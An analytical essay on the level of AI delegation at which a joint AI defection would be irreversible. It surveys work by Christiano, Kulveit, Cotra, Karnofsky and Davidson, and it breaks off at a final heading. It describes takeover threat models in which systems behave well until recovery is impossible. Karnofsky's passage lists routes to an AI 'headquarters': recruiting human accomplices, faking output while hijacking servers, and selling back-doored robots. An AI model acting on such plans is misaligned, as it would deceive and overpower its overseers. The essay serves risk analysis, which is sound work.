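# How much AI delegation would make a joint AI defection irreversible

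## The question and its terms: delegation, joint defection and irreversible loss

Companies, governments and armies hand AI systems a growing amount of work that people used to do themselves or approve step by step. People can reverse any one of these transfers as long as they keep the skill, equipment and authority to take the work back. Some researchers worry that the transfers could add up until society as a whole is too dependent on AI to do this. If many of the systems then turned against their operators at once, people would have no way to restore control.

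Paul Christiano made an early version of the claim in *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay on what might happen if nobody solves AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. He wrote that as automation spreads, society reaches a point where it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", meaning one that strikes many systems at about the same time. He gave no figure for that point. He expected the catastrophe to come in a bad period, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would misbehave under the shock, their misbehaviour would push others into conditions that their training did not cover, and frightened people would make things worse.

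### Why the incentives would change

Christiano's argument starts with training, which tries out enormous numbers of policies (ways of behaving) and keeps the ones that score well. Some of these policies may seek influence for its own sake. By influence he meant control of money, institutions and armies as well as the power to persuade. Such a policy, if it understands its situation well enough, also scores well, because people entrust more to systems that perform well. Developers therefore cannot use the score to tell it apart from a policy that simply does its job.

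While people can still recover from a failure, an influence-seeking system does best by being useful. Christiano imagines an automated corporation that takes the money and runs, or a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources when its operators try to shut it down. A system that does this alone and early loses, because everyone else can still stop it. Once recovery is impossible, a system that joins a general breakdown can keep what it seizes, so its behaviour can change even if its goal does not. Good conduct while recovery is possible is therefore weak evidence about conduct afterwards. Christiano adds that if people are good at stamping out small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them.

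Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the comments under the essay that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they have reason to police one another. He pointed out that nobody could recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this does not make such a day likely. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on these questions, replied that a system might gain influence faster through a catastrophe than through the existing rules, or might expect people to take back what they had lost unless it acted first. He also doubted that defectors need much coordination, since many Chinese commanders became warlords in the same period without, in his view, needing a strong agreement among themselves. He thought today's leaders are restrained because most of them see nothing to gain from a coup.

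Ngo's objection somewhat weakens Christiano's original argument. Inability to recover makes a joint defection possible, but a given system benefits from joining only if enough others join too. Christiano included this condition in a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He compared the situation to a revolt or a coup, which has two stable states. In the first, no system moves because each expects the others to side with the people in charge. In the second, each expects the rest to defect and so has no reason to hold back. A war or some other shock could move the systems from the first state to the second, and so could a few early defectors whose success made further success look likely. He argued that the easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer early defectors it would take to start one.

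### What the terms mean

*Delegation* means letting an AI system carry out a function without a person approving each action. For example, a program has delegated power over payments if it can release them itself, but not if a clerk must release them. A *joint defection* is many AI systems turning against their operators at about the same time, either by agreement or because they share a cause of failure, such as the same flaw in thousands of copies of one model. A joint defection is *decisive* if people could not reverse it with the means left to them. The *threshold* is the lowest level of delegation at which a joint defection by AI of a given capability would be decisive.

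Defection is a narrower term than failure. During Christiano's talk, an audience member suggested that the point of no recovery had already passed, since a lasting failure of the power grid would kill a large fraction of humanity. Christiano said this was plausible but did not find it striking, and added that the failure of all cars might be enough to kill everyone. People depend on many machines whose simultaneous loss would be terrible. But a failed power grid does not interfere with repairs. According to the 2019 essay, his scenario differs from an ordinary accident because people afterwards still face a set of powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably cannot get rid of. Asked about the AI of the time, he guessed that if every system trained by deep learning turned on humanity at once, people would "probably be OK", depending on how clever the systems were about it. That was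 an offhand guess about much weaker systems than those of 2026.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, describes something close to the threshold. In its "state of vulnerability", AI systems have enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. This concept is broader than the threshold because it counts access that the systems could acquire themselves as well as access people have granted, so a society could be vulnerable while delegating rather little. It also includes malfunction as a trigger. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's distinction between passive loss of control, where people hand over important decisions out of trust or competitive pressure,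 and active loss of control, where AI systems work against oversight. In these terms, the threshold is the amount of passive loss of control that would make an active loss of control permanent.

### Share of what

People who quote a level of delegation as a single percentage may be counting quite different things. At a hypothetical port, AI handles nine in ten of the bookings, customs forms and messages, runs one terminal that a third of the cargo passes through, and steers two of the forty cranes. AI then performs near 90% of the port's tasks, accounts for 33% of its output and controls 5% of its cranes. All three figures are correct, and a newspaper could report any of them as the share of the port that AI runs.

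The first two are versions of the *share of work*, the fraction of tasks, labour or output in a sector that AI systems carry out. The crane figure concerns *physical capacity*, meaning the machines, plants and vehicles that act on the material world. *Coercive capacity* is the part of physical capacity that is armed or can otherwise compel people, together with the soldiers and police who do the same. AI's share of each can change separately. An army could let AI plan all its supply runs while people hold every weapon, and a small state could automate its border guns and little else.

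Christiano's essay does not settle which share sets the threshold, and the question is still open. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on AI takeover, complained that the essay's wording let people overlook robot armies. He argued that by the time of the catastrophe all armies worth anything would be robotic, so conflict with AI would mean facing military force that even a united humanity could not beat. Christiano agreed that command of the military was a central example of what he meant, but he thought the failure would come before AI could defeat a united humanity in open war, because there are easier ways to lose. If he is right, the threshold lies below the level of military automation at which AI would win such a war. Ngo returned to the essay a year or so later and found that it did not distinguish between shocks that people could recover from and shocks that they could not.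 He asked whether AI would have to control the armed forces or whether basic infrastructure would be enough, and how well the systems would have to cooperate to keep people from defeating them one at a time. He lowered his credence in the scenario.

### A worked example

Suppose that AI runs 40% of some function, measured by capacity, that people run the other 60%, and that 60% of the AI systems defect together. The fraction of delegated systems that defect together is the *joint share*, and the evidence on how large it would be is a separate question. Here the defectors control 24% of the function (60% of 40%), AI systems that still do what their operators ask run another 16%, and people keep their 60%. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the defecting systems have average capacity. If the defectors were the largest plants or the best-armed vehicles, they would hold far more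 than 24% of the capacity.

Other starting points can lead to the same hostile share:

| AI runs | Joint share | Hostile | AI-run, still usable | Held by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 24% | 16% | 60% |
| 40% | 100% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 60% | 40% | 24% | 36% | 40% |
| 80% | 30% | 24% | 56% | 20% |

Three of the rows contain a hostile 24%, but people's positions in them differ greatly. In the first row, people outweigh the defectors by more than two to one without any help from AI. In the last, they hold less than the defectors and depend on the 56% that stayed loyal. That 56% helps only if people can tell which systems are loyal. If they cannot, and they switch off or stop trusting everything automated, they are left with 20% against 24%. Christiano expects this dependence on loyal AI to be normal in a heavily automated world, where other AI systems detect and correct most bad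 behaviour by AI.

Let *r* be the largest hostile share that people and their loyal machines could still overcome, and *j* the share of delegated systems that defect together. The threshold is then *r* divided by *j*. If *r* is 30% and *j* is 60%, the threshold is 50% delegation. If all delegated systems defect, it drops to 30%. If only a quarter do, the formula gives 120%, so no amount of delegation would make the defection irreversible.

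Treating *r* as a constant overestimates the human side's ability to recover, because as delegation increases, people control less and eventually know less. Suppose the remaining side can overcome a hostile 30% when AI runs 40% of the function, but only 25% when AI runs half. With a joint share of 60%, the hostile part grows from 24% to 30% as delegation rises from 40% to 50%. It therefore passes the limit between those two levels, earlier than the simple division suggested. A more capable AI also lowers *r*, because it can do more with the same equipment.

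*r* depends mostly on the capacity to carry on without the lost systems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the systems, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that recovery is possible only if every relevant level of a society has systems that can absorb the failure of a part, reset and rebuild. Two countries with the same percentage of automation could therefore have different thresholds if one had kept working manual controls and people who had practised on them.

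### How long counts as irreversible

The definition of a decisive defection sets no time limit, and the answer depends a good deal on which limit one chooses. If "could not be reversed" means within a few hours, the threshold is low, since accidental computer faults already stop airlines and payment networks for that long. If it means within months, the test is whether people could restore food, water and power before the shortages killed them or the defectors entrenched themselves. If it means never, the threshold is highest, since survivors might rebuild over decades.

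A joint defection could become harder to reverse over time, unlike storm damage, which people repair day by day. Defecting systems that held factories and power plants could use that time to extend their control, so a defection that people could have reversed in the first week might be permanent by the tenth.

Published definitions of losing control disagree about whether it must be irreversible. Stix and colleagues found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat a loss of control as irreversible, whereas the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda from an international group of experts, describe it as having no clear path back. Stix and colleagues score events on severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Mild events that are easy to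 contain are *deviations*. Highly damaging events that people can still contain, perhaps at great expense, are *bounded* losses of control. They reserve *strict* for maximally severe and permanent events such as human extinction, and leave out disempowerment as too uncertain. The strict category therefore omits a decisive defection that most people survive. Sienicki and Sienicki cover this case with the category of permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the future and every realistic means of regaining it, possibly while remaining alive and well fed.

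Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, asked what separates a long delay from a permanent loss. He was writing about the slower half of Christiano's essay, in which AI systems gradually steer society by easily measured proxies, but his answer also applies to a joint defection. Competitive pressure, lobbying by those who profit and honest doubt about whether anything is wrong can each postpone a correction for years. The loss is permanent only if society can no longer function without the systems or the systems themselves oppose the correction. Clarke's example of dependence is agriculture, which persisted partly because people lost the skills of hunting and gathering. His example of opposition is New Zealand, where Māori chiefs each needed guns and at first gained from trade with the British, who later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. A joint defection would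 involve both dependence and opposition.

### Whether AI systems would want to

The threshold question is about what AI systems could do, assuming they want to defect. Christiano also separates ability from motive. In his talk, he said that if all the AI systems in a heavily automated world tried to disempower humanity, they would quite likely succeed, even in his optimistic futures. In those futures, people do not allow that much automation until they have good reason to be confident that the systems would not try.

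He is much less sure about the motive itself. In the essay, he writes that he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. In the talk he put the probability of the outcomes he feared at "tens of percent", and in the 2019 comments his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Such doubts affect the calculation through the joint share. If that share is zero, there is no threshold, even for a society that has delegated everything.

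## Whether the share of work or the share of physical and coercive power sets the threshold

Ngo asked about Christiano's essay whether AI would have to control the armed forces or whether controlling basic infrastructure would be enough. The answer depends on how people would reverse a defection. If they would do it by withholding work that nothing else can do, the threshold depends on how much of the work AI has taken over. If they would use soldiers, locked doors and the mains switch, it depends on who or what controls those.

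### The argument from work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest version of the view that the share of work matters most. It argues that economies, states and cultures mostly serve people, if imperfectly, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the paper puts more weight on the fact that these systems cannot run without people, which constrains them even when nobody organises. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has to avoid antagonising all of them.

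If AI replaces the labour, this constraint weakens. Strikes and boycotts also become weaker, since strikes achieve little when the employer can use machines instead, and boycotts achieve little if the boycotters no longer earn much. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did. Firms that profit from automation can also spend the profits on influencing law and public opinion, which spreads the effects beyond the economy. In the end people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes.

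As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues point out that labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century. They cite the historical argument that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them for taxes and military service. They also cite rentier states, which can more easily ignore their citizens because they live on oil revenue or similar income and do not depend on taxes.

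This argument is about slow change and does not require any AI system to turn on people. Applying it to a joint defection requires the extra premise that the leverage people gradually lose is the same leverage they would need in an emergency. That is partly true. Machines that seized a power station but could not repair its turbines would lose it once the engineers walked out. But the engineers' leverage comes from the machines' dependence on them, which the labour share of GDP does not measure. The labour share measures what workers are paid, and it could be 60% whether the economy would stop without them or could keep running at a reduced level.

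The premise that necessary workers have influence also has a large exception in slavery. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers, who had almost no say in anything because the owners had the weapons and the law. Retired people, by contrast, have no jobs but a great deal of political power. The essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* cites them as a reason democracy might survive automation, and explains their power by saying that the people with "the jobs and the guns" do not want chaos. In both cases, influence depends on what the people with weapons are willing to do.

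*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people who own capital do not need wages. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the AI's owners, and governments can tax whatever the AI earns for itself. The reply therefore predicts that power will concentrate in a few people's hands, and rates it about ten times less likely that everyone loses power while AI remains aligned. This is a good objection to the original argument, but it does not help much with a joint defection, because the owners would then own machines that no longer obey them. The reply itself assumes that misaligned AI does not sabotage the owners' investments.

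### The argument from force

The rival view is that the share of physical and coercive power sets the threshold. AI systems run on chips in buildings that need electricity and cooling, so whoever controls the buildings can turn the systems off. On this view, a defection by AI that does only paperwork cannot be decisive, however much of it the AI does, unless something stops people from shutting it off. A country could therefore automate most of its offices and stay below the threshold as long as people staffed its army and police.

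Sienicki and Sienicki agree that disconnecting a model that runs on known infrastructure is often a practical and effective safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues also support part of the case that coercive power sets the threshold. Human soldiers can refuse orders, and a security force that a government has antagonised can overthrow it or let others do so, but automation removes both checks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether military AI could ever permit such disobedience, and suggests that countries might be wise to insist that their adversaries keep people in control of their weapons.

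Automated forces are also easier to take over whole. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that an enemy would find a cyberattack on them unusually attractive, because it would gain control of the weapons as well as depriving the victim of them. The same would hold for a defecting AI system, which could acquire coercive capacity that people had delegated only to other machines. The share of an army's weapons that are automated may therefore matter more than which AI system officially runs them.

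The argument is weakest where it relies on people being able to shut the system down. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a shutdown requires people to identify the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without causing something worse. Copies in several data centres and jurisdictions make the second condition difficult to meet, and dependence on the system makes the third difficult. An organisation may have the legal right and the physical access to turn a system off but not dare to, because it has no other way of doing the work.

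*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) considers an easier case, in which people have a technical method for building AI that shuts down when asked. It still finds several ways they could permanently lose power. Shutdown might be too damaging once daily life depends on automated organisations. Organisations that use their veto might lose out to those that never do. People might also fail to coordinate, because each does best by keeping their own AI running while everyone else shuts theirs down.

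These are abstract scenarios that he published for feedback, and he does not estimate how likely they are. Two of them apply much less to an open defection, since a company has little reason to keep running an AI system that is attacking it. The harm from shutting the systems down would remain an obstacle. Even if an army occupied every data centre on the first day, hospitals, payments and food deliveries could stop working without the software running there.

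*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes two scenarios that show how the arguments from work and force can overlap. In one, robots take over nearly all jobs and later most political offices, and solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable. People protest, a few turn to violence, and the machines kill them. In the other, drones replace soldiers, and governments program them to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses certain lines. The retaliation escalates into a world war that the machines continue as people die out.

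Both stories were written to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone, so they are not evidence that either scenario would happen. In the robot story, the machines can defeat the protesters because the jobs they took over were physical. Taking over mining, driving and construction gives AI physical capacity as well as a larger share of work, unlike taking over accounting.

### Cotra's removal test

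AI's share of the work is hard to measure where people and machines do the same job together. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposes a test that avoids dividing up the credit in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence.

Take one sector, such as farming, and note its output. Now imagine that nobody can do any work in it, while every machine stays where it is, and see how far output falls. Then bring the people back, take away the AI systems, and see how far output falls this time. Cotra defines three stages by comparing the two losses:

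- *Adequacy* is the first time that removing the people costs less than 100% of output, so that the machines can just barely produce something alone.
- *Parity* is the first time that removing the AI systems costs more than removing the people.
- *Supremacy* is the first time that removing the people raises output. Cotra's example is chess, where a human partner can only hold a computer back.

If removing the people would cut output by 70%, removing the machines would not necessarily cut it by 30%. The two losses add up to 100% only if what people could produce alone and what machines could produce alone add up to what they produce together. On a modern farm they do not. Cotra reckons that yields would fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machinery, and by 100% without people, because tractors do not farm by themselves. Those losses add up to more than 190%.

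The figures below are invented, and show how a sector might move through the stages. Output with both people and AI is always 100.

| Stage | People alone | AI alone | Loss without AI | Loss without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 40 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| Adequacy | 30 | 5 | 70% | 95% |
| Parity | 15 | 20 | 85% | 80% |
| Supremacy | 10 | 105 | 90% | None (output rises 5%) |

In a joint defection, the last column roughly measures what people could withhold from the AI systems, and the column before it measures what the AI systems could withhold from people. The two may change at different rates. In the first row, people already depend heavily on AI, but the AI systems could do nothing without people. A defection at that stage might be a disaster for both sides, whereas after parity the AI systems would have the stronger bargaining position.

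The test is a limited guide to the threshold because it measures output, which doesn't directly show who would win a fight. It also removes one side entirely, whereas the hostile systems would still be there after a defection. Nobody can run the test on a real economy, and Cotra doubts that people would notice when a sector reached adequacy, because no company would hand its research to AI that could only just do it.

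Cotra thinks AI research and AI production will set the pace for other sectors. AI production includes chips, chip factories, the equipment inside them and the power plants that run everything. By the time AI reached supremacy in production, she expects it would have such a range of physical skills that human involvement would only hinder a physical task, even blowing something up. Every country would then rely completely on an automated military, and Cotra thinks AI systems could trivially take over. If she is right, AI would dominate both work and force at that stage, so the choice between the two measures would make no difference there, and the threshold would be somewhere below it.

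### AI that could do without people

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra 2026) describes a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair its own power lines and buildings. To keep growing, it would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations to run them.

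AI systems must be deployed as well as capable to meet this definition. They might be able to build and maintain power plants while people still did that work themselves. If everyone then died, the AI systems might not get enough robots into place before the grid failed, although Cotra allows that they might find a way round the problem. She regards this dependence on deployment as an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own production as soon as AI can handle it, and thinks anyone who expects otherwise disagrees with her about something important. Similarly, the threshold depends on deployment because AI systems in a sudden defection would at first have to rely on the machines already in place.

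Self-sufficiency matters most for extinction, because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. Taking control may require much less. Cotra concedes in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could plausibly take and keep control of the world while still needing people for important physical tasks.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, consider a society in which AI makes the decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. Lee thinks this would be possible at least a decade before robots could do everything people can do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would not put up with it. Cotra asks whether a few thousand people might be enough to keep such a society running if millions of robots did the rest. Lee says it would take tens of millions, because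 a robot might do 99% of a job and still need a person for the remaining 1%, and that person has to be in the right place, such as a particular mine in Chile or a particular telephone pole.

Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are necessary to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed. She worries that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, AI systems could manage with a small group of willing or coerced helpers. Here the argument from work depends on the argument from force, because tens of millions of workers in many countries would be very hard to compel, but a few hundred in one place might not be.

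### Two countries

Imagine two countries of the same size and wealth. In the first, office work is half of all work and AI does 60% of it, so AI does 30% of all work. All soldiers and police officers are human, and only they fire weapons. In the second, AI does only 5% of all work but controls 80% of the armed drones, which choose and attack targets without human approval. The first country has delegated six times as much work to AI as the second, but no control over its weapons.

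Suppose all the AI in both countries defects on the same morning. The defection ends as soon as people recapture or disable the machines, or the machines run out of something only people supply. People then have to restart essential services without AI. Suppose also that the shortages do permanent damage in both countries after 30 days.

| Invented figures, in days | Office country | Drone country |
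|---|---|---|
| People need this long to disable the machines by force | 2 | 60 |
| Machines can run this long without human help | 40 | 10 |
| People need this long to restart services without AI | 20 | 3 |
| People recover after | 22 | 13 |

Both countries recover. In the office country, soldiers walk into the data centres on the second day, and clerks spend nearly three weeks restarting payments and deliveries by hand. In the drone country, the army cannot beat the drones, but mechanics refuse to recharge and reload them, and the drones stop after ten days.

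Small changes can reverse both results, even if AI's share of the work and its share of the drones stay the same in both countries. If clerks in the office country have forgotten the manual procedures, so that restarting takes 35 days instead of 20, people need 37 days and the defection is decisive, even though the soldiers won almost at once. If the drones in the other country can force the mechanics to keep working, the ten-day limit disappears, people need 63 days, and the defection is also decisive.

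Force determines how quickly people can end the defection, and dependence on AI for work determines how long they can last and how quickly they can rebuild. This supports the argument from force in a limited sense, because a country whose soldiers can reach the machines at least gets the chance to rebuild. The example may still understate the danger to the drone country, since hostile drones could greatly shorten the 30-day limit by attacking power lines and warehouses.

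### Points on which everything else depends

National percentages also don't show where the AI is used. The drone country's 5% might be translation and customer service, or it might include the control rooms of the electricity grid. Sienicki and Sienicki take a position between the arguments from work and from force. They argue that a minor fault in an essential service may do more harm than a major one in equipment that little else relies on. Electricity supports communications, and communications support finance, government, emergency services and food deliveries. A failure can also hamper the response to it, as when engineers cannot coordinate repairs to a telephone network because the telephones are down. On this view, delegating a small share of work to AI could take a country past the threshold if that work is in essential services.

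AI itself may be becoming such a place. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 survey in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through a programming interface. A fault in one company's models could therefore appear in many firms at once. But the 88% figure measures how concentrated the suppliers are, not how many essential functions depend on them. If most of the firms use the models to draft emails, they could lose access for a month without much harm.

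People can also reroute around a critical point by keeping spare equipment, buying from another supplier or going back to emergency procedures. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that all of these can stop a failure from spreading. A firm that loses one model may be able to switch to another within days, but in a joint defection the other model may have defected too. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly note that backups that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same communications, institutions or sources of information. If two AI suppliers' models share a flaw, a trained clerk with a paper ledger is a better backup against it than the second supplier.

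Lee thought it quite possible that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is unwritten and held by thousands of specialists in Taiwan who each know the quirks of particular machines. These people are a tiny part of the world's workforce, but they currently give humans leverage, since AI could not replace its own chips without them.

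That could change. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this kind of knowledge because automating it would be profitable, and she thinks more capable AI might work much of it out from textbooks and trial and error. If the specialists then retired without training successors, the same critical point would give AI the advantage, even though the share of the world's work that is automated would barely have changed.

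Engineers can start repairing a control room that a defecting system has shut down, unless the system can also keep them out, for example with armed machines. A small share of work at a critical point therefore does the most damage when combined with some physical or coercive capacity, though that capacity may be far smaller than an army.

Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain of AI production, counting the workers, machines and power plants that sustain the current AI population, to find out how much leverage people still have. She would track over time how many people "could drop dead today without affecting the AIs", but she does not know the current number.

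## Published estimates of how many AI systems would be enough

Cotra does not give a number for how many people the AI systems would still need. Other writers have published numbers for AI systems and machines instead, such as how many AI systems a company could run or how few armed machines could overthrow a government. None of these is the threshold for an irreversible defection, though people often quote them as if they were close to it.

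The best-known estimate is in Holden Karnofsky's 2022 blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, which calculates how many copies of a human-level AI its developer could run. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report on how a few people might use AI to seize a country, makes a similar calculation for 2030. Tom Davidson, the report's first author, gave some much smaller numbers in two podcast interviews, one with 80,000 Hours and one with AXRP (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*).

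| Figure | Source | What it counts | How the source reached it | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | Cold Takes | Copies of a human-level AI that could run for a year | Computing used in training, divided by what one copy needs | The developer can use as much computing again to run copies |
| 1 million to 10 billion | Davidson and colleagues | Copies the largest AI company could run in 2030 | Forecast computing power, divided by estimates for a human brain | AI gets as much out of each operation as a brain does |
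| 5 million to 50 billion | Davidson and colleagues | Human workers who would put in the same hours | The row above, times five | Copies work around the clock |
| 1 million | 80,000 Hours | Expert-level workers plotting for one company head | 1% of the computing power used to develop the AI | Nobody notices the diversion |
| 10,000 | 80,000 Hours | Drones needed to seize a government | Davidson's guess, from past coups | Most of the army never fights |
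| 10% | AXRP | Share of AI systems secretly loyal to a coup leader | Davidson's reasoning about coups | The other 90% do nothing |
| 10, 60 and 150 | Davidson and colleagues | Soldiers who carried out three past coups | Historical cases | The rest of the army stood aside |

### Karnofsky's 300 million copies

Karnofsky bases his estimate on the fact that training a large AI model takes far more computing than using it. He considers a human-level system, meaning one that can do whatever a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He assumes that training such a system takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is a little over 300 million years, or run 300 million copies for a year each.

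This figure is an amount of running time, and the number of copies running at once depends on how quickly the developer trained the system. The same machines could run 300 million copies at once if training took a year, or about 1.2 billion if it took three months.

Both inputs come from Cotra's "biological anchors" report, an earlier estimate of how much computing human-level AI would need. Karnofsky chose figures that suit an early arrival, around 2036. He assumes that running a system takes about a tenth of the computing in the report's central estimate, and that training one takes about ten times what the report expects to be available by 2036. He says the report's central assumptions would give a larger population, because they imply a training run that uses much more computing. But the result depends heavily on both inputs. If a system needed 10²⁹ operations to train and 10¹⁵ per second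 to run, the same division would give only 3 million copies, roughly the size of the US armed forces including reserves.

Karnofsky estimates that 300 million copies of an AI system would be over 1,000 times the staff of Google and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He treats this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run on less, so their population might soon reach billions. He concludes that civilisation is in trouble if something with human-like skills wants to disempower humanity and has a population comparable to humanity's or larger.

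He doesn't claim that 300 million copies would be enough to win, or that 3 million would be too few. Since 300 million is well short of the world's workforce, his conclusion depends on later growth. The calculation also doesn't account for delegation, since all 300 million copies could be doing research inside one company while people still ran every other firm, power station and army unit without AI.

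### Winning without bodies

Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to switch off the servers would make things harder for the AI systems, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. He asks the reader to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people should worry about that population, and therefore about AI systems in the same position.

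To survive a shutdown, the AI systems would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers and factories safely. Karnofsky suggests several ways to get one:

- They could recruit human allies with money, threats or promises of good treatment later, and have them rent the property. On paper it would belong to people, so the authorities might not notice anything wrong.
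- They could exploit security holes in a company's servers and fake their output, so that the company thought they were hard at work while they used its machines for themselves.
- If they already operated drones and other military equipment, they could defend a piece of territory, or offer their help to a government in exchange for protection.

From there they could make money, buy more computing power, develop weapons, and sell robots with hidden back doors. Karnofsky thinks they could do some of this openly, as long as they were dangerous and ambiguous enough that governments hesitated to attack, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Once the headquarters was strong enough, AI systems elsewhere would join in. People could shut down the ones they caught, but would then lose the use of their own servers and robots, which would help the headquarters outproduce them.

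He calls this speculative, and it has weak points. Each route needs a willing accomplice, an undetected break-in or weapons that people have already handed over, and then enough time to build things. Governments can freeze bank accounts, blockade territory and cut off electricity. Having many AI systems would help with some of this, because they could try many approaches at once and outnumber the people working on computer security. But the plan's success depends mostly on how good the systems are at hiding and persuading, which the 300 million figure doesn't measure.

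Karnofsky expects that companies would hand AI a great deal of authority, including high-level business decisions and perhaps the operation of cars, robots and military aircraft, because it would be profitable. As in Christiano's account, the AI systems would mostly behave well until they had a chance to act together. However, he doesn't think a defection would require such wide deployment. If people cautiously limited human-level AI to a tiny part of the available computing power, the result would be what he calls, borrowing a phrase from Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One system could break into enough servers to copy itself, recruit a few people and start earning money, with little competition for the hardware.

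If he is right, the threshold could be close to zero for a capable enough AI, and limiting delegation would not protect anyone. This conclusion is much less certain than the claim that heavy delegation is dangerous, because the lone system would have to acquire everything that operators give the systems in the first scenario before anyone shut it down.

### Five million to fifty billion workers

Davidson and colleagues start from a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computing power equal to about 100 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and they assume companies get 40% of that in practice, for a total of about 10²³ operations per second.

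They then divide by the computing power of a human brain, which other researchers estimate at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The higher figure gives 1 million copies and the lower one gives 10 billion. Each copy can work all 8,760 hours of a year, nearly five times the 1,800 or so that an average American worker does. That produces the range of 5 million to 50 billion workers.

The ends of this range differ by a factor of 10,000, almost entirely because of uncertainty about how much computing a brain does. Davidson and colleagues think the upper end or higher is more likely. They think recent AI progress supports the lower estimates of the brain's computing, and that AI systems doing AI research would soon find ways to use each chip better. They also expect copies to be more skilled than typical workers, which they suggest could multiply output by another factor of ten or more.

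According to published estimates, AI could put orders of magnitude more labour into military research, hacking and strategic planning than the whole world does today. This is a fair description of the upper end of the range, where 50 billion AI workers would outnumber the world's roughly 20 million full-time researchers in all fields 2,500 to one. The low end of 5 million would equal only a quarter of those researchers, but a company could still put more labour than the rest of the world into one narrow field if it used most of its AI there.

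Karnofsky's estimate falls within this range. His 300 million copies, running around the clock, would work as many hours as about 1.5 billion people. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations use the brain to estimate how much computing AI will need. If human-level AI needed 100 times more computing than a brain, both estimates would be too high.

### Ten thousand drones

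The smaller figures come from thinking about coups, whose leaders don't need to defeat the whole army. In an interview, 80,000 Hours asked Davidson for the minimum set of robots that could stage one. He said that plotters have historically seized symbolic places, arrested the politicians in power and kept other units from intervening. He thought it might take "as few as just 10,000 drones" if AI were also very good at political strategy and at making its side look stronger than it was. He did not say what kind of drones he meant or how they would deal with air defences.

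In the report, Davidson and colleagues cite coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin), and 10 in Ghana as evidence that a small force can overthrow a government. They do not explain how to get from these numbers to 10,000 drones in the United States, the country Davidson mostly had in mind.

The 10% figure comes from an AXRP interview in which the host, Daniel Filan, assumed that someone using AI for a coup would need nearly all the systems to be loyal. Davidson replied that 10% would be enough if the other 90% were built to take no action in a constitutional crisis. He had made a similar point about human soldiers, citing the political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory that a coup succeeds by making everyone in the army expect it to succeed. A tenth of an army might win if the rest could not tell what their comrades thought, but Davidson agreed that a third would lose if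 the other two thirds all knew they were on the same side.

Seizing power is also easier than keeping it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic one because so many people were unhappy with its rule. If a country had automated only its army, he thinks the public would refuse to accept a coup and the country would stop functioning. Advanced AI could change this by weakening both strikes and soldiers' power to refuse orders, as Kulveit and colleagues also argue. Davidson also imagines a million drones following people around to make sure they do their jobs. That is a hundred times as many as he thinks might be enough for the coup itself, though neither number comes from a calculation.

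### What carries over to AI acting for itself

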